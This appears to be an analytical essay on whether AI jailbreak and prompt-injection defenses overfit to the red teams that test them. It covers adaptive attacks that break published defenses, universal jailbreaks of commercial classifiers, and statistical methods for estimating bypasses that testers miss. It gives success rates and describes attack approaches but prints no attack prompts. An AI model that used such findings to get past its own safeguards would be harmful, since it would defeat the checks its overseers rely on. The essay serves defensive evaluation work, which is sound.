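A low attack success rate can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The creators of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after replaying a fixed set of known attacks or running a weak automated search. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defense, used far more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

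Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. The four separate classifiers did little better, and even the most resistant, PIGuard, failed against adapted attacks 71% of the time.

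The MetaSecAlign result bears most directly on overfitting, because the model's creators had trained it on attacks and hoped it would learn to resist others. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They point to earlier research on image recognition, where such training gave meaningful protection only if the attacker kept searching for new attacks during training. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack that the search could produce.

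However, the jump from 2% to 96% combines any overfitting with the effect of a better attacker. The new attackers were stronger than the old ones, and some could see a classifier's confidence scores, which the public can't. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defense in isolation, and they wanted to know whether it could be broken at all, not how much work that would take. A full safeguard stack with account bans might hold up better. Still, the experiment shows that a low success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of how well a defense will stop new ones.

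It also shows that two kinds of attacker can get different results on the same defense. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer relying on the automated search would have thought nearly a third of the scenarios were safe.

Some of the developers' own results have the same limitation as the old tests. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which became "highly resistant to GPT‑Red’s attacks." This resistance is a team A result in the table above, and it would look the same whether or not the training had helped against other attackers. The drop from 10.0% to 0% for OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 is also a team A result.

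### Anthropic's classifiers and three groups of attackers

Anthropic's classifiers make a better test case, because groups with very different methods have attacked them. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that bounty testers had made about 198,000 attempts to break the company's newest system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. The testers found no universal jailbreak. They found one "high-risk vulnerability," an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. It took 30 hours to discover.

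That is an impressive result, but bounty testers had also found no universal jailbreak in the previous version, after 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks in that version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. So the program had already once missed universal jailbreaks that other testers could find.

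The newest system may still be stronger. Its bounty testers found one high-risk vulnerability, compared with five in the previous version, but they also made far fewer attempts. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 such findings on average. If findings occur at random, the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%, so the counts alone are too small to show an improvement.

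It's unclear whether the classifiers had overfitted to the bounty testers. The experts may have been better at finding bypasses. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on synthetic examples, which would give them less opportunity to learn individual testers' habits. The bounty testers may also have all tried similar attacks, in which case their failure was little evidence that other attacks would fail. Testing too narrow a range of attacks can make a developer overconfident even if its classifiers have learned nothing from the testers.

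A month after Anthropic's paper, UK AISI announced a fully automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025, and for the classifier that checked requests to GPT-5 on November 6 and 7, 2025. People had earlier spent about 3,700 hours attacking a previous version of Anthropic's classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak.

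The January and February results don't contradict each other, because they concern different versions. Anthropic began trying out its newest system on real traffic on December 1, a few days after UK AISI's test. The January result doesn't show that the new system would have stopped the attack.

A later experiment comes closer to answering that question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) applied the attack to 25 harmful biology requests on each of three Claude models, then ran the exchanges through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Between 92% and 100% got past it. The classifier judged whole exchanges, as in Anthropic's newer design. But the January system also checks the model's activations, and that check contributes slightly more than half of the final score for a suspicious exchange. Running finished exchanges through a classifier may not test that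 part.

Few people could have carried out the original attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that development took months and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack also triggers a very large number of flags, and OpenAI had exempted the institute's accounts from bans. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, and these results don't show that they fail to do so.

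Both companies have since developed mitigations specific to this attack. The institute warns that better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Such monitoring would probably generalize better than a classifier trained to recognize the attack's output, because any automated search that needs a huge number of attempts should produce similar patterns. Testing the monitoring against a different automated attack would show whether it generalizes.

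### What a longer search by the same team shows

The main evidence against overfitting is that UK AISI itself now needs much longer to find a universal jailbreak. Davies described a rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours, which is a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the second system required a new attack instead of a public one.

This was probably more than luck. Suppose that a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of its search. The chance that it is still searching after time *t* is then

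*P*(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/*μ*)

where *μ* is the average search time. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the second search would have taken at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The estimate for each system is still very imprecise, because one seven-hour search is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric."

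The cause of the increase is less clear. The institute describes the two only as "leading systems," so they may have come from different developers. Davies says that recent models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so a difference in developer could explain part of the increase.

The increase could also have come from defenses overfitting to UK AISI, which had spent two years reporting its jailbreaks to these companies. If their fixes worked only against the institute's style of attack, its searches would get longer while other people's stayed short. Its searches would also get longer if the fixes worked against everyone, so even a large increase can't distinguish between the two explanations.

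There are two good reasons to think that at least some of the improvement is general. First, the public attack no longer sufficed, and most casual attackers would try public attacks first. Second, UK AISI keeps changing its methods, which makes it difficult for defenses to overfit to them. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks.

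Some fixes also block attacks other than the ones that prompted them. The retrained classifier in Peng and colleagues' experiment blocked most variants it hadn't seen. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks Anthropic had never used for training. The best version of their check on the model's activations let through only about 1.4% of the attacks, so it had learned much more than the habits of the people in its training data.

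Those 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set, though, so nobody was adapting to the new classifiers. A test set also gradually loses its independence as developers use it to make decisions. When Cunningham and colleagues combined classifiers, they chose the weights that did best on these same exchanges. This probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well for the best combination. But a team that makes many such choices can overfit to its test set without training on any of it.

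A record of many searches would be more informative than one time. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes counting how many strategies an attacker tries before the first success. If *S* is that number, the discovery curve

*D*(*s*) = *P*(*S* ≤ *s*)

gives the chance of a jailbreak within the first *s* strategies. The curve depends on which strategies a team tries and in what order, and that makes it useful for detecting overfitting. If a fix blocks only A's favorite strategies, A will start with several failures and its curve will rise later than before. B's curve will hardly move.

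### Returning testers and new ones

OpenAI has a reasonable case for hiring the same private teams for each launch, since the teams build up techniques over time. A new team might spend much of a five-week testing period learning what a returning team already knows.

Attackers do better when they know the defense. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack beat a defense called MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full details. UK AISI was also a returning tester. Its experience outweighed whatever OpenAI had learned from its earlier reports, and it found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round.

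The drawback is that a returning team knows which bypasses used to work, but the developer has fixed those. If the team then fails, the safeguards may be strong or the team may have run out of ideas. A contractor's failure may be harder to interpret than an institute's, because a contractor has less time for research between launches.

A developer can give a new team most of what a returning team knows. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human attackers the details of every defense, and OpenAI already gives its outside testers grey-box access. It would be better to hold back previous teams' reports until the new team has tried its own ideas, because reading them first may lead it to start from the same ones.

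If a developer can bring in only one team just before a launch, a returning team is probably the better choice because it will find more in the available time. If the developer can bring in two, the second should be new, and preferably a different kind of team. Three companies that all recruit from the same jailbreaking competitions may add less than one academic group with an unusual automated method.

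### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams attack the same version, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose A finds 12 bypasses and B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. A found 4 of B's 10, or 40%. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the bypasses that exist, A found about 40% of those too, so there are about 12/0.4 = 30. In general, if the teams find *n*_A and *n*_B bypasses and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

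*N* ≈ *n*_A × *n*_B / *m*

Together the teams have found 18 different bypasses (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 that neither has found. The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Found by both | Different bypasses found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

With numbers this small, chance has a large effect. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate of 30 to about 28, with a 95% interval from 18 (the number already found) to about 41.

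More seriously, the formula assumes that the teams search independently. Suppose there are 60 bypasses, but both teams use similar methods that can find only 20 of them. If one team finds 12 of those 20 and the other finds 10, about 6 will be on both lists, and the formula will give a total of 20. Having found 16 between them, the teams would conclude that only 4 remain, when the true number is 44. Similar methods therefore make the estimate too low, and so do bypasses that are easy for everyone to find. If the teams divide up the work, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

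Both teams also have to attack the same version. If the developer fixes A's findings before B starts, B can't find them again, so the overlap falls to zero and the formula gives no result. Since developers usually improve safeguards during testing, they would have to pause fixes for at least one round.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one bypass. FAR.AI had this problem when it calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, because a count of jailbreaks doesn't show which are separate and which are minor variants of the same one. In the example, a strict grader might decide that A's 12 findings are 6 techniques, that B's 10 are 5, and that 3 are on both lists. The estimated total would drop from 30 to 10, with only 2 unfound. A grader who counted every prompt separately might find no overlap. The number of prompts that work may be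 practically unlimited, so it only makes sense to count the underlying weaknesses, and it may take a developer's engineers to tell which prompts exploit the same weakness.

For these reasons, the estimate of how many bypasses remain is less useful than the overlap. If A found four of B's ten, A's list is incomplete, and the developer should be cautious about relying on a fix based on it. If A found nine of the ten, either A searched thoroughly or the teams are too much alike.

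Even closely related attack methods can find different jailbreaks. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two versions of an automated search that differed only in how they chose which attempts to pursue. In 120 runs on each of four small models, the two versions succeeded at broadly similar rates, but on every model each found some jailbreaks that the other missed. A developer who ran only one version would not have known about the jailbreaks that only the other found.

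### Tests that would settle the question

To measure overfitting directly, a developer needs a team whose findings don't reach the people who make the fixes. One round could work like this:

1. A and B separately attack the same frozen version, with the same access and the same amount of time.
2. The developer receives only A's reports and makes its fixes. An outside body, such as CAISI, keeps B's reports.
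3. The outside body replays B's attacks on the fixed version.
4. Both teams look for new attacks on the fixed version.

The replay in step 3 measures how well a fix based on A's reports blocks B's attacks. If B had 20 working attacks and the fix blocks 18, the block rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. Twenty attacks would be enough to tell a fix that generalizes well from one that barely does, but not to compare two good fixes. The new searches in step 4 are a harder test, because B can adapt to the fix.

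The teams' results also have to be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when researchers can meaningfully compare attack success rates, and finds common failures in well-cited jailbreaking studies. If team A gets 50 tries at each request and team B gets one, or if a stricter grader judges team B's answers, the difference between their success rates will be weak evidence about the fix. The teams should also use some requests that the developer has never seen, or the test will miss any overfitting to the developer's list.

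Withholding B's reports leaves known bypasses open. Before a launch, this doesn't harm the public as long as the developer receives the reports in time to act on them, but it uses up one of the few rounds available. On a live product, B should report anything severe immediately, even if that spoils the experiment.

A developer can test for this more cheaply, without a second team, by setting aside some of the reports it receives, training the new classifier on the rest, and checking whether it blocks the attacks it hasn't seen. The developer should set aside whole techniques or, better, everything from certain testers. If it chose reports at random, near-copies of an attack would end up in both groups and make the classifier look better than it is. The staff who design the fix shouldn't see the reports set aside either, since they could easily design it around them.

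A team can fill B's role only until the developer starts using its reports, and then the developer needs another team. Rotating teams would solve this for a while. At the next launch, B could help with the fixes while a new team, C, stayed out of them. A could return after a few launches, when its people, its tools and the safeguards had all changed. The supply of skilled teams is limited, especially for biology, so developers might need to share them.

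Developers have already done parts of this. Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges, and half of the prompts in one of OpenAI's Astra tests, came from attackers whose work the companies had kept out of training. But both tests used fixed attacks, and OpenAI's attacker was automated. Neither company appears to have published how often an independent human team succeeded before and after a fix based only on another team's reports, which is the result that matters most.

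Without hiring anyone new, OpenAI could have measured how well its fixes for GPT-5.6 worked against attackers whose findings hadn't informed those fixes. One of the four private teams that attacked the model would have had to withhold its reports until the last round. OpenAI would then have received about a quarter of the private teams' findings a few weeks later than it did.
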